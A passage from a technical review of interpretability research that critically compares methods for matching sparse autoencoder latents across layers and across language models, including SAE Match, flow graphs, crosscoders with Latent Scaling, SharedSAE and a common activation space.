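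The vectors do change length, however. Suppose the stream is (3, 0) after layer 5 and layer 6 adds (0, 4). The result is (3, 4). Its component along the first direction is still 3, but its length has grown from 3 to 5. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) found that stream vectors in Gemma 2 grow with depth and that the average threshold of JumpReLU SAEs grows with them.

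MLP and attention outputs don't accumulate like this. The MLP output at layer 6 contains only what that MLP adds, so a feature from layer 5 can remain in the residual stream without appearing in that output. If MLP SAEs at two layers have latents with the same direction, both MLPs write along that direction, but this doesn't show that a feature persisted from one layer to the other.

### Direction, firing pattern and new computation

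Even in the residual stream, a feature's direction and the tokens on which it is present can change separately.

| What the layer does | Decoder directions before and after | Tokens on which the latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the feature alone | Same | Same |
| Rewrites the feature along another direction | Different | Same |
| Copies the feature to another token | Same | Different |
| Computes a new feature from existing ones | Usually no close match | Usually no close match |

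For example, an MLP could respond to a component of $2d$ by adding $-2d+2d'$. This moves the feature from direction $d$ to $d'$ but leaves it present on the same tokens. Attention can instead keep a feature's direction and add it to new tokens. In "French wine", it might copy the feature for "French" to the word "wine", so a latent with that direction starts to fire on "wine" too.

Establishing what caused a latent to fire requires removing the earlier latent, or part of the layer's output, and checking whether the later latent still fires. Comparing directions or firing patterns cannot establish the cause.

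### Matching weights with SAE Match

Balagansky and colleagues developed SAE Match, which needs no text and pairs the latents of two layers one to one to minimise the total squared difference between their weights. When the decoder directions have length one, this gives the same pairing as maximising the total cosine similarity.

To account for scale, they fold each JumpReLU threshold into the weights. They divide a latent's encoder row and bias by its threshold $\theta$, multiply its decoder column by $\theta$, and set the new threshold to 1. A latent with a threshold of 2 and an activation of 6 then has an activation of 3 and a decoder column twice as long, so its contribution stays the same. The squared distance between two folded columns is

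$$\lVert\theta_j d_j-\theta'_k d'_k\rVert^2=\theta_j^2+\theta_k'^2-2\,\theta_j\theta'_k\cos(d_j,d'_k)$$

Each latent has exactly one partner, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total in every pairing, and the best pairing is therefore the one with the highest sum of $\theta_j\theta'_k\cos(d_j,d'_k)$. For decoders, this means folding gives more weight to latents with high thresholds and favours partners with similar thresholds. It doesn't correct for the overall growth of the stream, because doubling every threshold at one layer would not change the best pairing.

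Suppose $a_1$ and $b_1$ have thresholds of 1, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ have thresholds of 4. The cosine is 0.6 for $a_1$ and $b_1$, 0.7 for $a_2$ and $b_2$, and 0.8 for the other two pairs. Without folding, the method picks the two pairs with a cosine of 0.8, because their cosines sum to 1.6 and those of the first two pairs sum to 1.3. With folding, it picks the pairs with equal thresholds, which score 0.6 + 11.2 = 11.8, while the other two score 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4.

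The full method also compares encoder weights, which makes the overall scale matter because it changes the balance between the encoder and decoder terms. But in a test between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, comparing only decoder weights worked about as well as comparing both, while comparing only encoder weights worked poorly.

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents. Folding lowered the error between matched weights, measured on the folded scale, but this is weak evidence because folded matching minimises that error. Two other tests are more informative. With folding, a language model rated the descriptions of matched latents as more similar, and matched latents fired together more often.

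Almost no matched pairs had the same meaning before layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in L0 between the early SAEs, and choosing SAEs with more similar L0 improved the results. But L0 varied widely only in the first five SAEs, where it ranged from 59 to 141. From layer 5 to layer 10 it stayed between 68 and 77, so uneven sparsity can't explain the poor matches there. They also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions unreliable. Matched latents in early layers still fired together to some extent, which supports this explanation.

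For latents at layers 10, 12 and 20, the descriptions of their matches in other layers gradually became less similar to their own as the distance grew, but remained fairly similar for about five layers. Chaining the matches between adjacent layers worked for nearby layers but failed for more distant ones. Errors accumulate in such a chain, so if each step is right for 90% of latents, only 59% are still right after five steps.

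Balagansky and colleagues also tested skipping a layer by transferring the activations of one layer's SAE to the matched latents of the next layer's SAE and decoding them with that second SAE. From layer 10 on, this barely affected the model's predictions, but a control that decoded the activations with the original SAE, without any matching, also had little effect. SAE Match did worse than this control in the early layers and did as well only in later ones. The test therefore mainly shows that the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next.

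### Tracing a latent to its source

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) also compared decoder directions in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, but to find which part of a layer a latent comes from. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they found the latent with the most similar decoder direction, measured by cosine, in each of three other SAEs, trained on the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. They trained their own attention SAEs because Gemma Scope's read vectors with 2,048 numbers, while the stream's have 2,304, and cosine is undefined between vectors of different lengths.

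If only the earlier stream contains a similar latent, the layer probably passed the feature on. If a module's output also contains a similar latent, the module probably modified the feature. If only a module's output contains one, the module probably created the feature. If no SAE has a similar latent, the method cannot identify where the feature came from. Laptev and colleagues link these matches from layer to layer to build what they call a flow graph.

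They then checked which of the matched latents were active together with the later latent in Gemma 2 2B. Up to about layer 5, many latents had no active match. From about layer 16 on, more and more had an active match in the earlier stream, and after layer 18 fewer had one only in the MLP output. This agrees with SAE Match's better results in later layers.

Laptev and colleagues also removed the matched latent's contribution to see whether the later latent stopped firing. For matches in the earlier residual stream, removing the most similar latent was much more effective than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. For matches in the MLP and attention outputs, it made little difference which of the two they removed, so the best match there is weaker evidence of what makes the later latent fire.

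A new feature may also depend on several earlier ones, none of which points in its direction. Droste and colleagues tested this in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They collected groups of three latents from Pythia-160M: one in the stream after layer 7, one in the MLP output of layer 8, and one in the stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and called the effect strong if the last latent's activation changed by at least two standard deviations.

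The effect was strong in 38,125 of 262,735 groups, or 14.5%. In 88.0% of these strong groups, neither of the other two latents had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the affected latent. In a smaller test on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 53.6%. When the MLP latent and the affected latent did have a cosine of at least 0.7, the effect was strong 70.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% across all groups.

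These results show that a flow graph based on cosines omits many causal links. They don't mean that decoder cosine misses 88% of persisting features, because one latent can help cause another without capturing the same feature. The results also show that new features often depend on existing ones. Removing a latent from the earlier stream strongly changed an MLP latent in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs.

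### Comparing what latents respond to

Balcells and colleagues compared activations instead, because decoder cosine gave unpromising results in their early tests. They ran GPT-2 Small on 10 million tokens and compared each latent with every latent in the next layer's SAE. They counted a latent as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent in the next layer. A latent for panic had such a match at every step from layer 0 to layer 6.

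More than half of the latents at each layer had no match in the neighbouring layer, and about 80% had none in the later layers. In Gemma 2, by contrast, matches improved with depth. The studies differ in model, SAE design and criterion, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

A latent without a match may capture a feature that is still in the residual stream but missing from the next SAE, in which case the feature should appear in that SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues checked the error along the unmatched latent's decoder direction and found no sign of the feature. This makes a simple omission unlikely, but the error would also contain no trace of the feature if several latents in the next SAE represented it together.

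They also looked for latents that combine earlier ones. A latent for Estonia almost never fired unless two latents in the previous layer also fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. They say this resembles a logical AND, but their measure doesn't test whether the Estonia latent fires whenever both of the others do, as a true AND would require. On average, removing an earlier latent had a larger effect on later latents whose activations were more similar to its own, but the relationship was weak.

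Cao and colleagues' semantic optimal transport falls between comparing directions and comparing firing patterns. When two latents come from different layers, it takes the activation vectors for both latents' strongest tokens from the same layer. It then weights each token by how strongly the latent fires on it and calculates the transport cost between the two latents. A latent that fires on "Paris" can therefore be close to one that fires on "Lyon" if the model represents the two words similarly. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant leaves its weights unchanged, so differences in scale between layers don't affect the comparison.

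The table shows how often a language model judged the descriptions of matched latents to be similar, based on 100 sampled pairs per setting.

| SAEs compared | Semantic optimal transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, layers 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
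| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, layers 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

In the residual stream, semantic optimal transport's advantage over decoder cosine is too small to matter with 100 pairs. For MLP outputs, the advantage is large. This is consistent with MLP outputs not carrying directions forward, but the model and the SAE design also differ. The test also favours semantic optimal transport, because the language model wrote the descriptions from the tokens that activate each latent, and the method matches latents using the same kind of information. When Cao and colleagues replaced latents with their matches inside the model, all three methods affected its predictions almost equally. This replacement test may be insensitive, since even the matches with 6.6% accuracy did about as well as the others.

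### The common seed in Gemma Scope

SAE Match, the flow graphs and Cao and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 all use SAEs from Gemma Scope. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them it had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same seed. If so, SAEs of the same shape at different layers started from identical weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this shared initialisation.

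This objection is serious because a shared initialization can make dead latents match, and may also make working latents converge to the same one of several equally good directions. Such matches would be real similarities between the two dictionaries, but separate seeds would produce fewer of them.

Some evidence suggests that a common seed has a limited effect. With a common seed, latents with the same index start from the same weights, so if the starting weights determined the matches, most matched latents should have the same index. But when Balagansky and colleagues compared latents by index, without any matching, the errors were high. Those errors are averages, so a minority of latents with the same index could still be similar. Counting how many matched pairs have the same index would settle this, since chance would produce only about one such pair in a whole dictionary. A common seed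 also didn't produce good decoder matches between the Gemma 2 MLP SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide stronger evidence from GPT-2, where they trained 21 SAEs per layer from different seeds. Latents that recurred across seeds were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. If the compared layers had different seeds, shared starting weights can't explain these matches. If they had the same seeds, shared starting weights should have raised the match rate most for unstable latents, whose directions depend most on those weights. Either way, many of the matches in GPT-2 probably reflect the model, but this doesn't show how many of the matches in Gemma Scope do.

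The result also means that a latent without a match may not have disappeared from the model. At layer 7 of GPT-2, about a quarter of latents lack a match in an SAE trained with a different seed. About the same share would lack a match in a separately trained SAE on the next layer, even if that layer changed nothing.

A direct control would train SAEs from several seeds at two neighbouring layers and make three comparisons. The results might look like this:

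| Hypothetical comparison | Shared fraction |
|---|---|
| Same layer, different seeds | 70% |
| Neighbouring layers, different seeds | 60% |
| Neighbouring layers, same seed | 75% |

In this example, moving to the next layer lowers the shared fraction by 10 percentage points, and using the same seed raises it by 15. If the last two rows were equal, the objection would fail. The runs with different seeds should also use different training data orders, because a fixed order can raise agreement too. Gemma Scope has only one seed, so this control requires training new SAEs.

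### One dictionary for several layers

Applying one layer's SAE to another layer avoids having to match latents between two SAEs, so the problem of common starting weights doesn't arise. We can simply check whether a given latent fires at both layers. Droste and colleagues did this within a single layer. They ran the same SAE on the residual stream with and without the MLP's output, and used the difference to measure how much the MLP changed each latent's activation.

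An SAE is less suited to activations from layers farther from the one it was trained on. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 5 and an activation of 6 at layer 10, where its SAE was trained. If the same pattern is present at layer 8 but the vectors are 30% shorter, the pre-activation is only 4.2 (ignoring the bias) and the latent doesn't fire. The SAE may also fail to detect a feature whose direction differs between the two layers, and it has no latents for features that exist only at the other layer.

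Training one SAE on several layers reduces these problems. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, added a small router that selects one layer for each token and passes that layer's activation vector to a shared SAE. They did this because different features are most active at different depths. In Pythia-160M, a latent for visual media terms was most active in early layers, and one for expressions of time was most active in late layers. But the shared SAE uses the same decoder directions for every layer, so it can't represent a feature whose direction changes between layers with a single latent.

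A crosscoder can, because its latents have a separate decoder direction for every layer. Its encoder also has separate weights for each layer and adds up their contributions:

$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}x^{(l)}+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat{x}^{(l)}=W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}f+b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}$$

If a latent's decoder columns are long at layers 5 to 9 and close to zero elsewhere, it contributes only to those layers. The angle between its columns at two layers shows how much its direction changes between them. Column lengths can be compared across layers only after correcting for the growth of the residual stream, since a feature that grows at the same rate as the others will have longer columns at later layers.

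Each crosscoder latent has a single activation for all layers, so a crosscoder needs more than one latent to represent a feature that is present at layer 5 on two tokens but persists to layer 9 on only one of them. Shi and colleagues add that this makes it hard to adjust a feature at one layer, and that a crosscoder over $L$ layers needs about $L$ times as many parameters as an ordinary SAE. Their crosscoder for Llama 3.2 1B yielded only about 200 interpretable latents, compared with over 3,000 for a TopK SAE. They caution that they had no official code to work from and that the activation cutoff they used for both may have been too high for the crosscoder.

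## Comparing features across models

Decoder cosine similarity is rarely useful for comparing latents from different models, because the models' activation spaces usually have different numbers of dimensions or unrelated axes.

Fine-tuned models are a partial exception, since fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained shared dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, giving each latent one decoder direction per model. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 90% of the latents that both models used in one dictionary, and for 61% in another. Some of this agreement may arise because each latent's two directions were initialized to the same random values.

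For models trained separately, researchers compare the latents' activations on the same text instead.

### Lining up the tokens

Measuring activation similarity across two models requires token positions that both models share. These are easy to find if the models use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokeniser splits "unhappiness is" into "un", "happiness" and " is", and another splits it into "unhapp", "iness" and " is", the models have processed the same text at only two points, after "unhappiness" and after " is". Only the activations at those points are comparable.

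Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, sample beginnings of texts and keep those that end at a token boundary in every model. *SharedSAE* goes through the token sequences in parallel, extends a window until every model's tokens spell the same text, and takes the activation at the window's last token. Both methods skip token boundaries that the models don't all share, such as one after "un", so a latent that fires only on word fragments may seem to have no counterpart. Adding another model rules out few further positions. For each model that Kim and colleagues tested, at least 99.8% of the boundaries shared by the other models were also boundaries in its own tokeniser.

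### Matching latents after training

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues matched latents between two one-layer models by how strongly their activations correlated. Two studies extended this approach to larger models in 2024. Wang and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues compared several pairs of transformers that share a tokeniser. According to *SharedSAE*, both studies found counterparts for only a minority of latents.

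Lan and colleagues focused more on how the matched latents are arranged than on individual matches. They proposed that SAEs for different models may learn different latents that are arranged in similar ways. Three latents in a two-dimensional space illustrate the difference between sharing latents and sharing an arrangement.

| Latent | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
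| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

Each latent's direction in model A is perpendicular to its direction in model B, so their decoder cosine similarity is zero. But model B's directions are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances between latents are the same in both models.

Lan and colleagues tested for such similarity in four steps:

1. They ran both models on the same text and paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most with its own.
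2. They discarded pairs that seemed unreliable.
3. They listed the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in the same order for both models and scored how similar the two lists were.
4. They shuffled the pairing and computed the scores again to find the chance level.

They used two scores that ignore rotation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then measures how well the two sets of distances agree in rank. It gives 1 for the table above, and −0.5 if we wrongly swap latents 2 and 3 in model B. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each list to its main axes, then finds weighted sums of those axes that correlate across the pairs. SVCCA is more lenient than RSA because it also ignores stretching along the axes it keeps, which changes the distances between latents that RSA compares.

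For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Almost every pair of layers scored significantly above chance, except those that included a model's first layer. Middle layers were the most similar. The pairing therefore reflects some shared geometry between the two dictionaries. But with thousands of feature pairs, even a weak relationship is statistically significant, and an RSA of 0.195 means that the distances between features agree only weakly across the two models.

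Latents from two models can match well individually without being arranged similarly. In some comparisons, paired latents had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

### What the filter does to the claim

The second step removes most of the latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs in which a latent's five strongest activations included punctuation, a blank or padding. They also dropped pairs whose two latents had no word in common among their strongest tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, this left 4,796 pairs from dictionaries of 32,768 latents, or 15%. About 20% typically remained across the main experiments, but only 7% did in a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1.

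Filtering can also change the scores substantially. Removing pairs with a repeated partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 for one pair of Pythia layers. In a test with two seeds on a small model trained on children's stories, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens instead had no effect, so having fewer pairs does not explain the increase.

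Lan and colleagues suggest that latents for punctuation are hard to match because a model may gather information about the preceding words at punctuation tokens. A latent that fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" might represent names, while one that fires on the mark in "that cat ate!" might represent food. If so, the filter removes some of the latents that depend most on context and keeps those tied to particular words. The high scores then show that the arrangement is similar among latents that respond to the same words in both models, but not that most of the two dictionaries correspond.

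Shuffling all the pairs is also a weak control for this claim, because it breaks the word-level match between paired latents as well as any finer correspondence. A stricter control would shuffle pairs only among latents that share a top word. If the score stayed high, the shared top words alone would explain it.

The same concern applies to groups of latents with related meanings. Lan and colleagues selected latents whose top tokens included words for emotions, countries or times. In the Pythia comparison, 24 pairs for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling within the group. But the most common words among them, "free" and "pain", each appeared for at least four latents in each model. Latents for the same word may lie close together in both models, which would raise the score even if the models arrange emotions differently. In the Gemma comparison, the result for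 countries was not significant (0.39 against 0.17).

The text samples were also small, with 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for the Gemma models. Rare latents fire only a few times in samples this size, so they can easily be matched by chance, and those matches would also pass the filter for shared words. Tripling the Pythia sample gave similar results in all but one layer, so chance matches probably don't explain the overall pattern.

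### Baselines from seeds and untrained models

Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn different features, so a similarity score between models is only meaningful next to a score between seeds. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds for each layer of Pythia-70M and found an average SVCCA of 0.376 for SAEs of the same layer. This is lower than the 0.70 between two different Gemma models, but it isn't a fair baseline. The SAEs in the seed test were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with over 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs, and only 2% to 4% of their feature pairs usually survived the filter. A fair baseline needs SAEs trained in the same way as those in the comparison between models.

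Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs for the trained Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy with random weights. The similarity scores were very low, and only about 1% of feature pairs remained after filtering. Running SAEs on the same text therefore does not fully explain the similarity between trained models.

Peng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect features to match across models. If two models build their representations from the same atomic features, SAEs trained on the same texts should recover the most frequent of these features in both, even if the directions differ. But their uniqueness theorem concerns one model at a time and doesn't imply that two models have the same atomic features. They also found that features persist across SAE widths in two embedding models, but this doesn't imply it either, because they compared each model only with itself.

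### Crosscoders and relative decoder norm

A crosscoder trained on two models makes matching features unnecessary, because each latent has a single activation and one decoder column per model. Researchers use crosscoders for model diffing, the study of internal differences between two models, typically a base model and its fine-tuned version.

Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, compared the lengths of each latent's two columns. If the base model's column has a length of zero, the latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model and seems to be new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues write this relative decoder norm as

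$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

The value is 0.5 if the base and chat columns have equal length, 1 if the base column is zero and 0 if the chat column is zero. A latent counts as chat-only if its value is at least 0.9, which means the base column is at most a fifth as long as the chat column. Latents with values between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared.

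### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues found two ways a crosscoder with an L1 penalty can label a latent chat-only even though the base model has the same feature. The penalty is the latent's activation times the sum of the lengths of its two columns.

They call the first artefact complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and its feature has strength $s$ in the base model. If the base column has length $b$, its squared error and penalty add up to

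$$(s-b)^2+\lambda b$$

which is lowest at $b=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets a column of length 0.8, but a feature of strength 0.15 gets no column at all. The feature is still present in the base model, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the feature in the base model, but with other latents. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and two columns of length one has a penalty of 2. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a penalty of 1 each, so the total is the same. Splitting the feature can even reduce the number of latents needed. If the feature is sometimes present in both models, sometimes only in the chat model and sometimes only in the base model, an accurate description needs one latent for each case. A chat-only latent and a base-only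 latent can reconstruct all three cases with the same total penalty.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each with a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But in about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired strongly mainly in different contexts. In those cases, the two models may represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which is a real difference between them.

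### Correcting the count

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to detect both artefacts. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution $f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$ that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is close to 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and close to 1 for a latent equally present in both.

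For example, suppose a feature has strength 2 in both models whenever it is present. If it is present in the chat model on 90% of the tokens where the latent fires, and in the base model on 45% of them, the multiples are 1.8 and 0.9 and the ratio is 0.5. Complete shrinkage can be detected by fitting the latent to the base model's reconstruction error instead of its activations. Fitting it to the reconstruction detects latent decoupling.

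They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalise the length of the columns. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, and a feature split into two latents takes up two of those places, so training discourages splitting. The table shows how many latents each crosscoder assigned only to the fine-tuned model, and how many of these were counted as false because a ratio exceeded 0.6.

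| Models compared | L1: latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more training on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

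The two crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B had the same width and similar sparsity but different training objectives. In one, 4.3% of the latents were chat-only, compared with 0.2% in the other. A count of model-specific latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training objective.

The cutoff of 0.9 also misses some model-specific latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number that passed the cutoff. Only 13 latents in the L1 crosscoder had both ratios that low.

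The two Gemma crosscoders nevertheless captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour. Minder and colleagues replaced the base part of the reconstruction with the chat part, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the output with that of the unmodified chat model. With either crosscoder, the replacement closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first few tokens. The crosscoders differ in how they divide the information among latents. In the BatchTopK version, the half of the tested latents with the highest relative decoder norm closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 version, a high relative decoder norm did not identify the latents that mattered.

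Even a latent that passes every test may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that now fires in different situations.

### The bias towards shared latents

BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents, because it keeps the latents that contribute most to both models combined. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, takes precedence over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. When they selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed Latent Scaling did not increase.

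Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a latent reserved for model A has no connection to model B, so B's reconstruction error can't pull it towards a shared feature. They used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and describe this as the first use of crosscoders to compare models with different architectures.

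The design was first tested on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were present in only one model. It found more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also usually had more false positives, some of which were shared concepts and some of which matched no real concept. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which suggests that training a crosscoder only briefly makes the models look more alike than they are.

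For real models, they needed a test that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. Latents from the reserved parts were more likely to get the highest exclusivity score than the most one-sided latents from an ordinary crosscoder. For shared latents, the two designs had almost the same distribution of scores. A high score could also mean that the linear map translated the direction badly, so the comparison between designs is more reliable than the score of any one latent.

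Some of the exclusive latents correspond to known differences in behaviour. One in Qwen controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese government's positions, and one in Llama controls claims of American superiority. The ordinary crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Qwen latent.

This design is useful for finding differences, but it can't measure how many there are, because Jiralerspong and Bricken chose how many latents to reserve for exclusive features (5% in the main version). Training it on two identical copies of one model would give a useful baseline. The reserved parts would still contain latents, and all of them would be false positives.

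### One dictionary for four models

In a crosscoder, a latent fires for all the models or for none of them. *SharedSAE* gives each model its own encoder and decoder, with a list of latents common to all the models. It covers four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families.

For half of the training steps, the method chooses the active latents using all four models. Each model's encoder computes latent activations, the method scales them so that no model dominates, and the latents with the highest totals across the models become active in every model. For the other half, the method uses the activations from one randomly chosen model to select the latents for all four. The loss includes each model's own reconstruction error and a cross-reconstruction error, which measures how well one model's decoder can reconstruct its input from another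 model's latent activations.

When models select latents jointly, their active sets are identical by construction, so agreement between the sets is informative only when each model selects latents separately. Results can differ greatly between the two. SPARC, an earlier method that always selects latents jointly, had higher correlations between models than SharedSAE under joint selection but lower ones under separate selection. Switching from joint to separate selection also reduced SPARC's explained variance for Gemma 3 from 0.631 to 0.251.

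When each model selected its active latents independently, activation correlations between models were 1.8 times as high for SharedSAE's latents as for those of separate SAEs matched after training. This comparison favours SharedSAE, because its cross-reconstruction error trains the encoders to produce similar activations. The paper acknowledges that its results on some measures may follow from the loss.

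Reconstruction quality is better evidence of what the models have in common than agreement between their encoders. Training can force four encoders to use the same latents, but the reconstructions would suffer if the models had little in common. SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% that separate SAEs explained. The four models can therefore share one set of latents that captures most of what separate sparse dictionaries capture.

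Part of that common content may come from the text itself, because all four models process the same words and a latent for the current word would work for any of them. Adding a model with random weights to the shared dictionary would show how much of the 96.6% depends on what the models have learned.

The paper also reports that decoding one model's activations for another explains 74.9% of the variance on average. But this figure uses joint selection, so the choice of latents depended partly on the receiving model.

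Descriptions are a less direct but more independent test, because the loss has no term for meaning. A single description of each shared latent scored about as well as descriptions written for separate SAEs. The comparison included only descriptions that had already passed a clarity test, so it doesn't show that most shared latents mean the same thing in every model.

### A common space and an unseen model

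Kim and colleagues align the models before training an SAE, by mapping each model's activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has its own linear adapters into and out of this space, and all the models share small neural networks that process the vectors inside it. The adapters are trained to preserve each model's activations, to allow one model's activations to be reconstructed from another's, and to place the same text at nearly the same point for every model.

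The common space was built from four source models, which were versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. One TopK SAE was trained on this space, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time. On new text, the active sets of two source models had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.59 to 0.61, compared with at most about 0.001 for random sets. An overlap of 0.60 means that the two models share 24 of their 32 active latents. A latent for cardinal numbers had an overlap of 0.85, and one for nationalities had 0.82.

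Karne found an overlap of 0.13 between unrelated sentences, so the chance level for random sets is too low a baseline. Scoring different texts in the common space would give a proper one, and an overlap of 0.60 would almost certainly still be well above it. Mei and Ma found an overlap of 0.69 within a single model after adding punctuation to the prompt, although they used a different kind of SAE.

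OLMo 2 7B provides the most interesting test, because the SAE was not trained on its activations. OLMo's overlap with the four source models was 0.60 to 0.61, no lower than the source models' overlap with one another. The SAE's latents are therefore not specific to the models in its training data.

The SAE was not trained on OLMo's vectors, but Kim and colleagues fitted OLMo's adapters on 100,000 text positions, using a loss that pulled each OLMo vector towards the average of the source models' vectors for the same text. The SAE applies a fixed rule to every vector, and almost any such rule, possibly even that of an untrained SAE, will produce similar active sets from nearly identical vectors. The overlap of 0.60 therefore mainly measures how well the adapters work. Running an SAE with random weights on the same vectors would show how much the learned latents add.

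The adapters' success still implies that OLMo already contains most of the information that places a text in the common space, in a form that a linear map can extract. OLMo's encoder adapter is linear and feeds into a network that Kim and colleagues had already frozen, so it can't do much computation of its own. It also worked on documents not used to fit it. Given an OLMo vector, the closest match among the source model's vectors at 3,600 positions was the one for the same text over 99% of the time. Fitting adapters of this quality required no more than 10,000 positions.

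Another experiment suggests that the translated activations are also usable. Kim and colleagues passed one model's activations through the common space into another model's upper layers. In 72% to 88% of cases, the receiving model predicted the same next token as it normally would. The two original models agreed with each other less often, by 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points.

Mapping OLMo's activations into the common space and back preserved only 73% of their variance, compared with at least 96% for each of the other models Kim and colleagues added in the same way. They attribute this to OLMo's activations having 4,096 dimensions while the common space has only 3,072. The size of the loss supports their explanation, since 3,072/4,096 is 75% and their method first rescales the activations so that most directions count about equally. The SAE receives only what the common space preserves, so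 it could miss features specific to OLMo without lowering the overlap.

The overlap of 0.60 describes only models already known to align with Llama. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested whether a linear map could carry each candidate model's activations into Llama's space well enough to identify the matching text among 4,096 options. Candidates succeeded either at least 90% of the time or at most 5% of the time, and they kept only the first group. The excluded models would be a better place to look for features that models don't share.
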